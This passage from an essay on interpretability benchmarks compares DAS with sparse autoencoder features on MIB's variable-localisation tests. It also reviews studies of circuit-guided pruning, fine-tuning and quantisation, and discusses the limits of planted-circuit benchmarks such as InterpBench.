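*MIB* also tests whether researchers can find a particular variable inside a model. This test is closer to a comparison between narrow and broad hypotheses. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) is given the variable in advance and learns directions in the activations that behave like it, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features from general text without being given the variable.

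The arithmetic task shows how the scoring works. To add 17 and 25, a person would add 7 and 5, carry a one, and get 42. Adding 30 and 47 involves no carry, so its carry is zero. If we used that zero in place of the one in the first sum, the answer would be 32. The benchmark makes the same swap in the model, using the activity that supposedly represents the carry, and checks whether the model's answer also becomes 32.

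The table gives the percentage of such swaps that produced the expected answer in Llama 3.1 8B. The first number is the average across layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer. The last three columns use features that the method didn't learn for the task, including single dimensions (individual numbers) of the activation.

| Variable | DAS | Single dimensions | Sparse autoencoder features | Entire activation |
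|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, colour questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| A city's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| A city's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| The carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best on every variable here, and the sparse autoencoder features did worse than the single dimensions they were supposed to improve on. *MIB* describes the success of DAS as unsurprising, since it was the only method that could shape its features to fit the variable, and treats it as a target for the other methods. The autoencoders' poor performance is more informative, because if their features matched the units that the model computes with, it should have been easier to pick out a city's country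 or continent.

But the other methods were also given the variable to look for. After the autoencoder had learned its features, the developers used the proposed algorithm to choose which of them to swap. The benchmark therefore compares features learned for a particular variable with features chosen for it from an existing list. It doesn't test whether someone browsing the autoencoder's features would have thought of the variable, or whether someone using DAS could have found it after starting with the wrong hypothesis.

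The addition task suggests what happens when the hypothesis may be wrong. In Gemma, no method averaged above 33% for the carry, which the developers describe as chance level. In their best layers, DAS reached 35% and the autoencoder features reached 44%. Gemma splits a number into separate digits, and it may not use a carry at all, or it may store the carry in a form that these methods can't isolate. The developers know how people add but not how Gemma does, so a low score could mean either that the method failed or that there was no carry to find.

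For IOI, the benchmark's developers tried to separate the position of the repeated name from its identity, two signals that Wang and colleagues had found in the four S-inhibition heads. They tested every way of dividing the heads between them, and the best assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and identity to head 8.10. DAS did better by using directions within the heads, but its typical error was about 1.5 logits, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56 in Wang and colleagues' sentences. Knowing where to apply DAS would have been much harder without the earlier claim about those four heads.

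One team in the 2025 competition extended DAS with non-linear functions. For Llama, the average score rose from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 75% to about 84% for its continent, but it did not improve for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can appear to find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't use, because the method can learn to compute the variable itself. The team's simpler version did about as well as its more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring. A better control would be to look for a variable in a network known not to contain it.

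### Does knowing the circuit help to change the model?

If a method has found the parts that matter for a task, researchers should be able to use them to change the model more effectively. Seth and colleagues tested this by comparing circuit-guided changes with similar changes guided by other criteria or made at random. They report results for Llama 3.2 3B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and some results from other models.

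Their first test was pruning, in which they removed the 30% of components that each method ranked as least important:

| How the components were ranked | Accuracy kept after pruning |
|---|---|
| Expected effect on the loss (Taylor) | 103% |
| Learned mask over the circuit (IBCircuit) | 99% |
| EAP-GP, a variant of EAP-IG | 93% |
| EAP, using a single gradient | 87% |
| EAP-IG | 57% |
| Random | 52% |
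| Size of the weights | 50% |

Three of these circuit methods did far better than random pruning, but a standard method that requires no circuit did best. EAP-IG, the strongest method overall in *MIB*, was only slightly better than random pruning. The original model answered 75.5% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, so a pruned model that kept 57% of that accuracy answered only 43% correctly.

Seth and colleagues compared ten methods and found that those with more faithful circuits, as measured by patching in altered activations, tended to produce pruned models that performed worse (rank correlation −0.78). They caution that they tested only one model, one task and one random seed. The result still suggests that a circuit can explain a behaviour well without reliably showing which parts of the model we can safely remove.

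They also tried training only the 30% of parameters that the circuit ranked highest. The best circuit-guided version reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for a random 30%. With 300 test questions, this difference could easily be due to chance. Across 16 combinations of model and method, the average difference was −0.1 percentage points. Training only 30% of the parameters helped preserve the model's general language ability, but a random 30% worked just as well.

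In a third test, they stored most of the model's weights at lower precision and used the circuit to decide which to protect. Circuit guidance wasn't significantly worse than treating all components alike, which is little evidence that it helps. Faithfulness under ablation did predict how much accuracy the model kept (p = 0.031), but this was one of three correlations they reported for the test, and it wouldn't pass a Bonferroni correction.

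Seth and colleagues think the benefit depends on how much an intervention relies on the ranking. Pruning removes a component completely, so a mistake does a lot of damage. In selective training, the number of frozen parameters seems to matter more than which ones are frozen. This explanation is plausible, but they have not yet tested how much the results vary across random seeds for the search.

### The limits of a planted answer

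Planted mechanisms are probably easier to find than learned ones. Each InterpBench model has only one circuit, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components. Producing the intended circuits also required penalising influences from outside them, which suggests that training doesn't normally confine a computation so neatly. The planted circuits also weren't designed to include anything like GPT-2's backup name movers.

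InterpBench argues that a method which fails on these simple networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced models. This seems reasonable as a rough guide, but there may be exceptions, because a method can fail on a simple network when something about that network is unusual. For example, ACDC did badly on the compiled networks when it used activations from other inputs, even though the same setting gave its best results on several circuits that researchers had found by hand in language models.

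Known-answer tests may also favour people who start with a list of possible algorithms. The person who writes the program and the person who lists the candidates will probably think of some of the same algorithms. A trained network may use one that neither would have listed, such as Fourier transforms for modular addition.

DAS has a similar advantage when the right variable is given in the benchmark. In practice, a researcher might have 20 plausible variables and not know which, if any, the model uses. They would have to run DAS on all 20, and a good method would need to reject the wrong ones as well as find the right one. A fairer comparison with sparse autoencoders would count the unsuccessful DAS runs, and also the time people spend looking through thousands of autoencoder features before they notice one that suggests the right variable.
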